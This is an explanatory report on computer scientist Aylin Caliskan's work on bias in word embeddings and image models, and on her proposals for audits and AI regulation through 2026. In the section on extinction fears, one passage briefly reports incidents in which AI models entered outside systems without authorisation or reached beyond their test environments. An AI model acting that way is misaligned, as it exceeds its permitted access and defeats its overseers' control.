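# Aylin Caliskan's views on AI harms, accountability, auditing and regulation

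## Biased word embeddings and the 2021 call for regulation

Aylin Caliskan is a computer scientist who studies the biases that artificial intelligence systems learn from human language and images, and how those biases affect people. She is an associate professor in the Information School of the University of Washington, where she co-directs the Tech Policy Lab, and a nonresident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, D.C. According to Brookings' profile *Aylin Caliskan*, she earned her doctorate at Drexel University, was a postdoctoral fellow at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and taught at George Washington University. Brookings first appointed her a fellow in 2021.

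Caliskan's best-known work concerns word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, learned from the words that appear near it in large text collections. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, so "nurse" ends up closer to "hospital" than to "gearbox". Developers use these lists in search engines, translators and résumé screeners. If the source text often places one group's names near unpleasant words, the lists for those names will be close to the lists for unpleasant words.

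Researchers distinguish two kinds of harm that AI bias may cause. Representational harm is depicting a group in a demeaning, stereotyped or incomplete way, as when an image search for "doctor" returns almost only men. Allocative harm is giving a group less of something, such as jobs, loans or school places. Caliskan's main proposed safeguard is the third-party audit, a test of an AI system by someone independent of the firms that build or use it.

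### From translated pronouns to a measure of bias

Caliskan's native languages are Turkish and Bulgarian. Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", for he, she and it. In 2015 and 2016 she often used translation programs, partly to text her family in Bulgaria, and she told Hendrix (2023), in *What Are We Building, and Why?*, that they consistently turned "o bir doktor" into "he's a doctor" and "o bir hemşire" into "she's a nurse". Nothing in the Turkish sentences gives a gender, so the programs were supplying one. (Her later work found similar errors in ChatGPT.)

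She looked for the origin of the pattern with Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton. Her 2016 talk on implicit bias in language models won a best talk award at the privacy workshop HotPETS, according to her CV (Caliskan, 2021). The three posted a preprint that August, and the journal *Science* published the final paper in April 2017. For the preprint, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), they ran 50 occupation words through Google Translate. The program used "he" for most of them and "she" for about a quarter, and the gender association of each occupation's embedding almost perfectly predicted the pronoun.

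Caliskan and her co-authors adapted a psychology test, the Implicit Association Test, to measure such associations. The original test records how quickly people pair concepts on a screen; most people pair pleasant words with flowers faster than with insects. Their version, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), replaces reaction time with closeness between embeddings. It measures how much closer one set of words is to pleasant (or career) words than another set is.

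The calculation has two steps. Take a set A of pleasant words and a set B of unpleasant ones. Each name or other target word w gets an association score:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A positive score means that w lies closer to the pleasant words. For two groups of target words, X and Y, the effect size is then:

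d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] ÷ standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Suppose the two names in X score 0.10 and 0.06, and the two in Y score −0.02 and −0.06. The means are 0.08 and −0.04, a difference of 0.12. The sample standard deviation of all four scores is about 0.073, and 0.12 divided by 0.073 gives an effect size, d, of about 1.64. Because the standard deviation is calculated across both groups, d can never exceed 2.

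The effect size d also measures only the gap between two groups, not whether the system associates either group more with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones. Adding 0.10 to each of the four scores leaves d at 1.64, even though the names in Y now lean towards the pleasant words too, but less strongly than those in X.

The team ran its main test on embeddings that Stanford researchers had made with a program called GloVe from 840 billion words of web text. They compared 32 European American names with 32 African American names by their association with 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. In the *Science* version, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) report an effect size of 1.41 in favour of the European American names, with a p-value of about one in a hundred million. The original psychological experiment, on 26 people, had produced an effect size of 1.17. They warn against comparing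 the two figures directly, since the "subjects" of a WEAT are words. They also tested names from a 2004 field experiment in which economists answered job advertisements with identical résumés and applicants with European American names got 50 percent more interview offers. The embeddings showed the same preference, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 depending on the list of pleasant words.

The size of the bias depends a good deal on the text. When the team repeated the main name test with embeddings from another program, word2vec, and a smaller collection of Google News articles, the effect size fell to 0.58, though it pointed the same way and remained statistically significant. For a test of young against old people's names, the effect size was 1.21 on the web text but −0.08, effectively zero, on the news text. The team attributed the weaker results to rare names, whose embeddings are noisier.

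The gender associations of the 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States. This complicated the question of remedies, because the associations that reproduce a stereotype about nurses also reflect employment fairly accurately.

Caliskan made both points to journalists in April 2017. She told Hess, in *A.I. Is Just as Sexist and Racist as We Are*, "It was astonishing," and said it was "kind of scary that we replicated every single one of them". In Popular Science's *Language is training artificial intelligence to replicate human bias*, she said that an AI trained on human language will "necessarily imbibe these biases" because language carries cultural facts and statistics about the world. When the reporter for Quartz's *The reason why most of the images that show up...* asked who was responsible for keeping the bias from affecting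 society, she answered, "I would say all of us." She said that everyone in the development process had to answer for the ethics of an application and that a human expert should check its output, but she did not mention regulators.

### The dispute over debiasing

In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed reducing bias in word embeddings by changing the numbers in them, a method they called debiasing. In their preprint, Caliskan and colleagues were sceptical of it and described it as "fairness through blindness". They thought of an AI system as perception followed by action, and in their view debiasing alters what the system perceives rather than how it acts, which is what needs correcting.

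Their first reason was that prejudice can return through proxies, meaning other words that correlate with the deleted association. Second, what counts as prejudice changes over time and differs between cultures, so no one can write a permanent list of associations to delete. Third, the same association can be harmful in one use and necessary in another. A program that rates job applicants should not link women with nursing, but a historian's program that estimates from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work needs that link. Narayanan made a similar case in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* (2017), where he proposed treating biases as part of the language and stating explicitly which ones are acceptable in machine learning.

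By 2021 Caliskan had become more critical of debiasing. The preprint granted that it "has its place", but her Brookings report of that year, *Detecting and mitigating bias in natural language processing*, calls it "not a feasible solution". She adds that in languages whose nouns have grammatical gender, the same numbers encode both the stereotype and the grammar, which makes the two hard to separate. Embeddings probably also hold properties that nobody has discovered yet, so an engineer who removes a known association cannot be sure what else is being removed.

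The argument against debiasing is strong if debiasing is meant as a complete cure, but weaker if it is one measure among several. A developer who builds only a résumé screener loses little by deleting statistics that a historian would need. The 2016 paper itself recommends choosing training texts with as little prejudice as possible, which also changes how the system represents the world, only at an earlier stage. Its rule that remedies must fit the application still holds, and it makes whoever decides how a finished system may be used responsible for correcting bias.

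### What she asked for in 2021

In the Brookings report on natural language processing, the branch of AI that handles text, Caliskan shifts her focus from developers' ethics to law. She writes that no regulation provides for audits of this technology, which reaches billions of people.

Her main reason for urgency is a feedback loop. People write text that contains stereotypes, and embeddings trained on that text reproduce them. Translation tools, text generators and other applications use the embeddings and put their output on the web. Developers then train new embeddings on text from the web, including this output, propaganda and political advertisements. Caliskan calls this the "AI bias cycle" and warns that it may amplify existing bias as well as preserve it.

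She does not measure the amplification, but a simple example shows how it could happen. If 60 percent of the doctors in a body of text are men, a translator that always picks the likelier pronoun for "o bir doktor" will produce sentences in which every doctor is a man. A model trained on those sentences would then learn from data more skewed than the original text. The size of the effect depends on the share of machine output in the new training text, and the report has no figure for that.

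Caliskan recommends that auditors track the size and type of bias in what algorithms produce, such as the information that social media platforms retrieve for users. She would require companies and agencies to pass third-party quality and fairness checks before they use AI in decisions about people. She also wants standards for training data that reveal which populations a dataset represents and whether influence operations, machine-written text or large amounts of political advertising have contaminated it.

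She also wants researchers to get access to commercial models. Her example is GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI had released the year before and that cost roughly 12 million dollars to train. Outsiders could query it but could not inspect its embeddings or training text, and she writes that studying the harmful side effects of such models "is not possible" without these. This is overstated, because her own report includes a bias that anyone with query access could find. When GPT-3 was asked for the gender of a doctor, its response was that "doctor" is a masculine noun, and when it was asked about a nurse, its response was "It's female". Inside access matters more for learning where a bias comes from.

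Access also conflicts with privacy. Caliskan acknowledges that privacy laws prevent developers from sharing training text, and that researchers had extracted personal information from large language models. She proposes standards for sharing models and data with researchers, public declarations of what data companies collect and how they use it, and a federal privacy law to hold companies responsible for mass surveillance. She does not explain how to reconcile a stricter privacy law with wider sharing.

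Her last major request is for a diverse workforce trained in both AI and ethics. She argues that people from many social groups are more likely to anticipate and notice bias before a system is deployed, and can help gather more representative data. In the 2016 preprint, she and her co-authors wrote that diversity and ethical training among developers, "while useful, do little" against the kind of bias they had found. The two statements are compatible if the new workforce's job is to catch bad outputs, which a more diverse team may well do even though it cannot change what billions of web pages contain. Still, she gave diversity and training far more weight in 2021 than in 2016.

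### The case against self-regulation

Caliskan writes that companies, governments and "other powerful entities" cannot be expected to regulate themselves. Her argument has three premises.

First, fairness has many definitions. For example, a screening program might assess 100 applicants from group A, of whom 60 are qualified, and 100 from group B, of whom 30 are. If it passes 40 from A and 20 from B, all of them qualified, the result is fair by one definition, because two-thirds of the qualified applicants in each group pass, but unfair by another, because group A passes at twice the rate of group B.

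The second premise is that satisfying a fairness criterion in one context can discriminate against some group in another. In the example, the firm could equalise the pass rates by accepting 40 people from each group. It would then accept all 30 qualified applicants from B and 10 unqualified ones, but still reject a third of the qualified applicants from A.

Her third premise is that a firm can meet the measure and still discriminate. She cites work by Hongyan Chang and colleagues on adversarial machine learning, the study of how to manipulate learning systems, but a firm could also do this more simply, by choosing its 40 from group A carefully and its 40 from group B at random. The pass rates would be equal, but a qualified applicant from B would have a 40 percent chance of passing, compared with 67 percent for one from A.

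These premises imply that the public learns little from a company's statement that its system "is fair" until someone knows which definition of fairness the company used and how the system met it. To conclude that the company should not judge its own system, Caliskan also needs a premise about motive. She supplies one elsewhere in the report, where she says that technology firms profit from collecting personal data and have not been open about the everyday effects of their algorithms.

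An outside auditor, however, must also choose between equal pass rates and equal treatment of the qualified as the definition. The first two premises apply to the auditor as fully as to the firm. Independence helps with the third premise, because an auditor with no stake in the result has no reason to rig the measure, but this advantage shrinks if the firm picks and pays the auditor.

The objection shows that audits need a prior public decision about which measure applies to each kind of use. Caliskan comes close to this when she writes that regulation of consequential decisions could satisfy "appropriate fairness criteria" for protected groups, and the 2016 preprint used college admissions as a setting where people can decide how far fairness should override predictive accuracy. Neither text names a body to make the decision. An outside audit has a clear advantage over self-assessment when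 there is a published standard, because every firm must meet the same test and others can check the result. Without that standard, the auditor chooses the definition instead of the firm.

Another Brookings commentary, *Artificial intelligence and bias*, is much warier of new law. It accepts that bias in AI is a significant problem but warns against burdening developers with "hastily-drafted, innovation-stifling new regulations". It gives no example of a rule that had this effect. More usefully, it points out that outsiders often see only who got the loan or the job, and that a suspicious pattern may turn out not to be bias. That supports careful investigation, which is hard without the access to data and systems that Caliskan wants. Her proposals set no thresholds and name no enforcing agency, so they are too general to count as hasty drafting, and nobody could yet estimate what they would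 cost.

### Do embedding scores measure a harm?

Two criticisms concern the evidence behind the policy. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language systems and found that many never explain which system behaviour is harmful, to whom, or why. Thirty of the papers gave allocative harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Researchers studying embeddings were especially likely to justify their work by imagined effects on résumé screening that they had not measured.

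The 2017 paper fares better than most in this critique. Blodgett and colleagues credit WEAT with a grounding in social psychology, though they also list its result on names among the findings that researchers treat as self-evidently "racial bias". Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan had defined their terms. They called a bias "stereotyped" if it came from aspects of culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and reserved "prejudiced" for actions based on such biases.

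The 2021 report is more open to criticism because in it Caliskan moves from associations in embeddings to lost jobs and university places. Her main example is a résumé screener that Amazon abandoned, which had learned from the company's own past hiring. The example shows that a language system can disadvantage women, but not that a WEAT score would have predicted it. Blodgett and colleagues recommend treating representational harms as harmful in their own right. This gives her a stronger argument, because a translation system that makes every doctor a man misdescribes women whether or not anyone loses a job.

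The other criticism is statistical. Researchers found that bias in embeddings poorly predicts bias in the applications built on them. This is unsurprising, since developers train an application further on their own data, and a screener may rely on parts of the embedding that a test of names doesn't measure. If so, a firm could lower its WEAT score without changing its decisions, or get a bad score for a system that treats applicants evenly.

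Caliskan has since worked on this problem, which researchers call predictive validity, or how well a score forecasts the outcome it stands for. The title of a 2025 conference paper she wrote with Kshitish Ghate, Isaac Slaughter, Kyra Wilson and Mona Diab states that intrinsic bias, the kind measured inside a model, "correlates with downstream performance" in vision-language encoders. These encoders relate images to text, so the result does not automatically apply to the word embeddings of 2017 or to a hiring tool. In 2026 she, Damian Hodel and Jevin West introduced RPAM, a metric for associations in language models that they present as having high predictive validity for what the models write. Their emphasis on predictive validity suggests that she takes the criticism seriously. Her 2021 audit proposal also holds up fairly well, since the checks she wanted before companies use AI in decision-making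 can test the decisions themselves, whatever an embedding score predicts.

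## Image generators, chatbots and checks before release, 2022 to 2023

In September 2022, Caliskan and Ryan Steed published a Brookings commentary, *Managing the risks of inevitably biased visual artificial intelligence systems*, which extended her case for regulation from text to images. Her 2021 report had asked for outside checks before a company uses AI in decisions about people. In the fifteen months after the commentary, generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content from a prompt) reached the general public, and she began to ask for checks before a model is released.

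### The iGPT test

The main example in the commentary is iGPT, an image model that OpenAI published in 2020. It completes a picture much as a language model completes a sentence, predicting one pixel at a time from the ones it already has. OpenAI trained it on ImageNet 2012, a collection of 1.2 million images from Flickr and other photo-sharing sites, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers show that computer vision algorithms pretrained on ImageNet exhibit multiple distressing biases*. The model learned from the images without using their labels, so its training included no explicit information about what men or women usually wear.

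Caliskan and Steed gave iGPT pictures of faces and had it generate the rest of each image. It put women in a bikini or low-cut top 52 percent of the time. It put men in suits or career-related clothes 42 percent of the time and in revealing clothes only 7 percent of the time. Caliskan and Steed do not say how many faces they used. They also give no figure for women in career-related clothes, so the sexes can be compared only on revealing clothing.

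The figures cover only iGPT, although the commentary also names DALL-E 2, a newer OpenAI image generator, as a source of stereotypes. Later work suggests that the problem was not limited to iGPT. Caliskan's publication list includes a 2023 paper with Sourojit Ghosh on stereotypes in the image generator Stable Diffusion, including the "sexualization of women of color".

The researchers also needed a way to measure associations that do not show up in any one picture. In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (2020), Steed and Caliskan had adapted the WEAT, Caliskan's test for word embeddings, to the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent images. In these representations, photos of ties and suits lay closer to photos of men than to photos of women, according to an account of the study in the AI Incident Database, a public log of harms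 from AI. Some associations were harmless, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects, but others concerned age, gender, body weight and race.

Some of the biases were intersectional, meaning they affected a combination of identities and were not visible from race or gender alone. Suppose a model's pleasantness score is 0.05 lower for women than for men and 0.10 lower for Black people than for white people. If the two effects added up, Black women would score 0.15 below white men. If the actual gap is 0.25, an auditor who tests race and gender separately will miss the extra 0.10.

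Caliskan and Steed also warn of unfair job assessments, policing and border control, and of people using ready-made models for blackmail or to impersonate public figures. The clothing test is not evidence for any of these harms, but it is better evidence of representational harm than a WEAT score because it measures what the model produces. A woman can object to the software undressing her even if no employer ever sees the picture.

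### Bans, recalls, notice and audits

The commentary's policy proposals address how image models spread. A large model is expensive to build, but once its developer releases it publicly, other firms can use it in their own products for hiring, education or health care. No official record shows when, where or how they do so. Caliskan and Steed write that the harmful side effects therefore persist even after the developer updates or deletes the original model.

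Caliskan and Steed see promise in declaring some uses of AI unacceptable and requiring extra checks for high-risk products, as the European Union's draft AI Act then proposed. Under such rules, the same image model could be allowed without extra checks in a photo-editing app, need extra testing in a tool that assesses job candidates, and be illegal for another use. This fits Caliskan's earlier view that the right remedy for bias depends on the application. They do not name a use that they would ban.

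Another proposal is to issue safety updates and recalls for models, through a standard process for each type of model and for systems that combine language and images. A carmaker can recall a car with bad brakes because registration records show who owns it. AI has no such records, as the commentary notes, and a developer cannot delete a model from the computers of everyone who has downloaded it. Recalls would work best for models that a company runs on its own servers. Recalling other models would first require a register of deployments.

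Caliskan and Steed attribute two further ideas to researchers in AI ethics. One is a system for reporting harmful incidents, so that regulators and the public can see recurring problems. The AI Incident Database is a voluntary system of this kind. The other is telling people when an automated system makes a decision about them. Reporting depends heavily on this notice, since an applicant who does not know that software rejected her has no reason to report it. Even with notice, she sees only her own rejection, and finding out whether the software rejects women more often than men means examining thousands of decisions.

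Caliskan and Steed say in their commentary that third-party audits and impact assessments could help hold deployers to account. Deployers are the organisations that use a system on people, such as employers, rather than the developers that built it. An impact assessment is a documented study of whom a system may affect and how. Caliskan and Steed cite the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a bill in the House of Representatives that would have required impact assessments of automated decision systems. But they add that audits "with a real expectation of accountability are rare". In 2021 Caliskan had written mainly about getting audits done. Here she and Steed recognise that an audit may have no consequences, though they do not say what should happen to a company that fails one.

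Their focus on deployers also leaves a gap, because an employer did not choose iGPT's training images and may be unable to change what the model learned from them. Auditing deployers can stop a harmful use, but the model will still have the same associations when another firm adopts it.

### Easy tools and slow effects

In *Interview with Aylin Caliskan*, published on the website AIhub in October 2023, Caliskan told Rafai (2023) that ChatGPT, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion had spread because they require neither programming nor knowledge of machine learning. Middle school pupils can use them because they only need to write a prompt.

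Ease of use matters because people make more images with an easier tool, so they can see more demeaning ones even if the tool produces them less often. If 5 in 100 images from a specialist tool are demeaning and its users make 100,000 images a year, they see 5,000 demeaning images. If a popular tool has a lower rate of 3 in 100 but its users make ten million images a year, they see 300,000. The popular tool's developer could truthfully advertise the lower rate even though people see sixty times as many demeaning images.

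In the interview, Caliskan is mostly concerned with gradual effects. She cites ChatGPT, which gave the doctor and nurse in her Turkish example the same pronouns as the older translation programs had. Plenty of doctors are men, so one such translation may do little damage. She thinks that people who repeatedly see the same pattern form a view of who belongs in which job, and that this slowly shapes human thinking and society. She also says the tools do more immediate harm by producing less accurate and lower-quality output in contexts involving underrepresented groups.

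Caliskan is more certain that the effect exists than of how large it is, and she concedes that researchers do not fully understand the impact on individuals or on the world. In 2025 she, Mattea Sim and three other colleagues published *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, a case study of gender-biased image generators. It supports the first step in her argument, that biased images can affect the people who see them. Testing her larger claim about society would require studies that follow users for years and separate the influence of AI from that of films, advertising and the people around them.

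### What a model could prove before release

Caliskan told Rafai that generative models need regulation and "technical guarantees" to show before deployment that they "do not cause as much damage or harm". She also said in the interview that all such systems will stay biased as long as society is, and that an unbiased dataset seems impossible in theory and in practice, which implies that no model could be guaranteed free of bias.

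Her words "as much" suggest a relative standard, which a biased model can meet, but she does not say what the model should be compared with. For example, an image generator might draw a man for 80 percent of prompts asking for a doctor, in a country where 60 percent of doctors are men. If the previous version drew men 95 percent of the time, the new one is a clear improvement. But it still exaggerates the share of men in the profession, and it is even further from an even split. A regulator could defend any of these three baselines, and the choice would determine whether the company may release the model.

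In the interview she says research has not yet settled which notions of fairness suit which settings. She is more open to changing models themselves than she was when she criticised debiasing in 2021. She says technical measures inside a model might balance how it represents social groups, although this "is not trivial", and she wants them combined with better training data and checks on the output. Having worked on bias since 2015, she says of her field that "we haven't made much headway."

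Two months later she told Hendrix that regulation was behind and that companies were releasing systems too fast for researchers to catch problems in time. She asked whether there was "a way to slow down" and wanted stronger standards and checkpoints before systems reach people and affect their opportunities. She called the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order "great", but warned that no solution would be permanent, because the systems change along with society and somebody has to keep dealing with their side effects.

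Caliskan's fellow guest, Batya Friedman, introduced the comparison with a bridge that needs yearly maintenance, and Caliskan took it up. Friedman also argued more explicitly for using regulation to slow the spread of technology. Caliskan put her argument as a question and did not propose a moratorium or a minimum waiting period.

Maintaining and checking a model for as long as it is in use would solve most of the problem with guarantees. A developer would show before release that the model stays below a published limit, and inspectors would return to see whether it still does. The later checks would also catch problems that tests of individual outputs miss, such as a small error rate across a vast number of users. For this, inspectors would need to know how people use the model, and Caliskan told Hendrix that the companies hold that information. Someone would still have to decide how much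 bias to tolerate, which is a political decision that more testing will not settle.

### Extinction fears and safety research

In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by AI experts and developers, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. On June 6 Caliskan joined three University of Washington colleagues on a public panel in Seattle about fears of AI. Bray reports in *Experts From the University of Washington Say Fear Surrounding AI Technology Is Misplaced* that Caliskan spoke about discrimination that was already happening in résumé screening, predictive policing and translation. She said that machines skew society's biases rather than simply copying them, because text from the internet does not represent society properly.

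Ryan Calo, a law professor, said that talk of extinction "seems like just a distraction" from present harms, though he granted that extinction "could happen if we're not careful". Bray attributes the view that the fear is misplaced to the whole panel but quotes nothing from Caliskan about extinction, so the article is weak evidence of her opinion on it.

Calo's claim about attention would be true only if concern about extinction took time or money away from work on discrimination. It need not, because independent testing, incident reports and access to models help researchers who study either problem. But legislators and auditors have limited time, and a law written for one danger may ignore the other.

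Since 2023, AI systems acting outside their developers' control have also become a present concern as well as a distant one, though the reported incidents do not amount to extinction. Mascellino (2026) recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that by September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

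Caliskan's own research has moved towards safety. She told Rafai that it was "now another concern of ours", and Caliskan's website now describes her field as AI ethics and safety. In 2025 she and six co-authors presented a benchmark for "personalized safety" in language models at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In a 2026 paper, she and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva treat bias as a safety problem. They examine bias against 93 stigmatised groups and how far it is reduced by guardrail models, which are separate models that screen another model's inputs or outputs. The paper appeared in the AAAI conference's alignment track, which covers work on making AI systems follow human intentions and values. Her team has also won a Schmidt Sciences award to study safety when language models engage in motivated reasoning, which in people means arguing towards a conclusion they already favour.

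### Outside audits of AI developers in 2026

Three years after the Seattle panel, Illinois passed the first American law to require independent audits of the most advanced AI models. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law will apply to developers that have over $500 million in annual revenue and train models above a set level of computing power. From 2028, they must hire an auditor every year. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and up to $3 million for later ones.

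This is much closer to an audit with consequences than what Caliskan and Steed saw in 2022. However, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. It also writes the safety framework that the auditor checks, so it keeps some of the freedom that Caliskan objected to in self-regulation. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming that companies comply "with their own standards".

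The audits cover "catastrophic risk" and not discrimination. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. If thousands of employers used a model that ranked Black applicants lower, the harm would not meet this definition, however many jobs those applicants lost. New York and California have similar laws that do not require audits, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that all three laws focus on the most severe harms and leave enforcement to the attorney general. People harmed by a model cannot sue under these laws.

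In September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI) signed a voluntary White House accord that includes outside audits. On December 3 they agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the accord a formal version of industry self-regulation, the approach Caliskan rejected in 2021.

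Mascellino's summary of the accord lists cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack other systems, but not discrimination. The list may be incomplete, so auditors could also look for bias. But their task is to assess whether systems work as their designers intended, according to another Reuters report, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). If a model's designers never considered how it treats women, auditors would have no intention to check that treatment against.

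The executive order that Caliskan welcomed in 2023 addressed algorithmic discrimination, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. President Trump's administration revoked the order on its first day in office, according to a legal article on Mondaq. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that resembles her checkpoint before release, because it invites companies to show the government advanced models before launch. But the new order is voluntary, concerns cybersecurity and gives the government no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

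## Usage data and legal liability for general-purpose AI, 2023 to 2026

General-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, can be used for many tasks that their developers did not fix in advance. In January 2024 Caliskan and the statistician Kristian Lum argued in a Brookings commentary, *Effective AI regulation requires understanding general-purpose AI*, that outsiders could not decide well what to test these models for before release because they did not know how people used them. In the same year Caliskan and two University of Washington colleagues published a study on whether people harmed by such models could hold the developers liable under American law.

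### Why a test needs a known use

Caliskan and Lum begin with a model that helps a bank decide whether to approve loans. It takes inputs in a fixed format and predicts an outcome, such as whether the applicant will repay. Nobody would use it to give medical advice, rank coffee shops or draft emails. An evaluator therefore knows whom the model might harm and can check, for example, whether it rejects creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men.

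People use GPT-4 for many purposes, such as writing code, editing documents and composing poems, and each has its own risks. Caliskan and Lum list several uses even within hiring, which the law regulates closely. Employers might use it to rate applications or summarise interviewers' notes, applicants to draft cover letters, and their former managers to draft references. A test for bias in the ratings would not show whether the references were biased.

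They conclude that regulators can't rank a model's risks until they know how people use it, and that without this knowledge everyone is "shooting in the dark". Caliskan had held since 2016 that how harmful a biased association is depends on the application, and in 2024 she added that outsiders could no longer list the applications.

The argument is weaker for harms that anyone can find by trying a likely use. A researcher can ask a chatbot to translate "o bir doktor" without knowing how many other people do so, and Caliskan and Steed found without user logs that iGPT put women in bikinis. Such tests can establish that a harm exists, while usage data would show how many people it affects and might reveal uses that nobody had thought to test.

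### Where the data could come from

Government mandates are one source of usage data. US federal agencies must send the Office of Management and Budget a list of their AI uses every year and then publish it, and a government report had already catalogued more than 700 uses. A 2023 Senate bill, S.3050, would have required financial firms to report the tasks they most often used AI for. Caliskan and Lum suggest extending such requirements to other highly regulated industries. These mandates would still miss use by private individuals, such as someone asking a chatbot about a rash.

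Surveys and interviews could reach that person, but people are unlikely to tell an interviewer that they used a chatbot for fraud or something embarrassing.

Developers' logs cover both kinds of use. Caliskan told Hendrix in December 2023 that "just a few companies" offered the most widely used systems and held the usage data, which might be proprietary. She and Lum concede that logs are hard to sort by type of use, that reports must protect users' privacy, and that companies may not want to give up a competitive advantage. They reply that AI companies have been asking lawmakers for regulation and, if they mean it, should supply the information that regulation requires.

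Caliskan and Lum discuss legal duties for banks and federal agencies, but they only urge AI developers to publish. This is a mild demand, given that Caliskan wrote in 2021 that companies could not be expected to regulate themselves.

Privacy is easier to protect in broad totals than in detailed data. Reporting that two million people asked for help with a cover letter exposes nobody, but a table of questions about a rare disease, broken down by town, might identify a patient. Evaluators need some of that detail because bias affects particular groups. Developers could protect both privacy and trade secrets by giving regulators detailed figures in confidence and publishing only the totals, but the public could not then check the regulators' conclusions.

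Outsiders can learn a little without the companies' help. Caliskan and Lum mention a public collection of 570,000 conversations with ChatGPT. In *Developing Story* (2024), researchers matched published news articles to conversations in one such collection, WildChat, and studied how two news agencies had used AI. They kept the agencies anonymous and did not claim to describe the whole industry. The method can find only uses that appear in the collection.

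### What developers have published

Developers have since published a good deal about usage. Caliskan and four co-authors examined this reporting in *A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use* (Balayn, Rao et al., 2026), a paper for CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They collected 111 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the research institute AI2. Three of the five work for Microsoft Research, so they were partly assessing their own employer.

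The documents they quote contain some substantial findings. Anthropic reported that people used its Claude models most for tasks from software engineering, writing and analytical jobs. It also sorted students' conversations into four patterns by whether the student wanted a problem solved or a text produced, and whether they worked with the model or just asked for the result. Each pattern made up 23 to 29 percent of conversations. OpenAI reported that 28 percent of employed American adults used ChatGPT at work, up from 8 percent in 2023.

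Balayn and colleagues built their framework from 40 other documents. It has seven questions about use: who uses AI, which system, where, when, what for, why and how. A report can answer each one for actual use, potential use (what people could do with the system now) or projected future use. The framework also covers the method behind each claim and the systems, users and conversations in the sample. Balayn and colleagues offer it as a guide for developers and policymakers, and do not insist that every report cover all of it.

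The questions about method and sample matter because readers can easily misread a usage figure. One report on students identified them by selecting conversations that seemed to be about learning, so it could have counted a teacher preparing a lesson as a student. Anthropic's student data also came from a single 18-day window, and the company warned that students' use probably varies over the year.

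The main weakness of the documents is that they describe potential use more than actual use. On average, 80 percent covered what people could do with the models or how they could interact with them, but only 39 percent covered what people actually did. A third (34 percent) stated no method, and only 11 of the 111 documents analysed logs on a large scale. Several discussed misuse by attackers, but none reported harmful uses by ordinary people who meant no harm. This last gap is the most serious for Caliskan and Lum's purpose, because an employer who unknowingly relies on a biased rating causes harm without meaning to.

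Developers also choose what to report. A list of a chatbot's most common uses could omit a use that makes up 0.1 percent of conversations, which is a million conversations in every billion. If employers were using those million conversations to rank job applicants, regulators would want to know. Balayn and colleagues accept that privacy and cost may explain some omissions, but suggest that some choices are strategic. They think the documents together give the impression that adoption keeps widening, and that this impression may discourage critical research and regulation.

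The companies have partly done what Caliskan asked in 2024, but they have supplied little of the evidence she was seeking. They are not solely to blame, because Balayn and colleagues know of no rigorous study of who needs usage information or what kind they need. A developer that wanted to help regulators would therefore have to guess what to disclose. A standard reporting form would fix that, and an outside auditor with access to the logs could check the completed forms.

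### Regulating models or their uses

Solon Barocas, one of the CHI authors, also worked on a legal paper that takes the point about context further. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a general-purpose model is a poor target for regulation. Systems for hiring, lending and tenant screening all help to make decisions about people, so a single law can address the risks they share. A general-purpose model can also write children's stories, legal documents and computer code, which raise questions of age-appropriate content, invented facts and security flaws respectively.

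These uses mostly have technical properties in common, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Legislators can measure such properties easily, but they are often poor proxies for harm. Wang and colleagues write that the resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The computing power threshold in the Illinois audit law is one such proxy. Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses and impacts instead, and looking at everything that contributes to the risk in a given use, not just the AI system.

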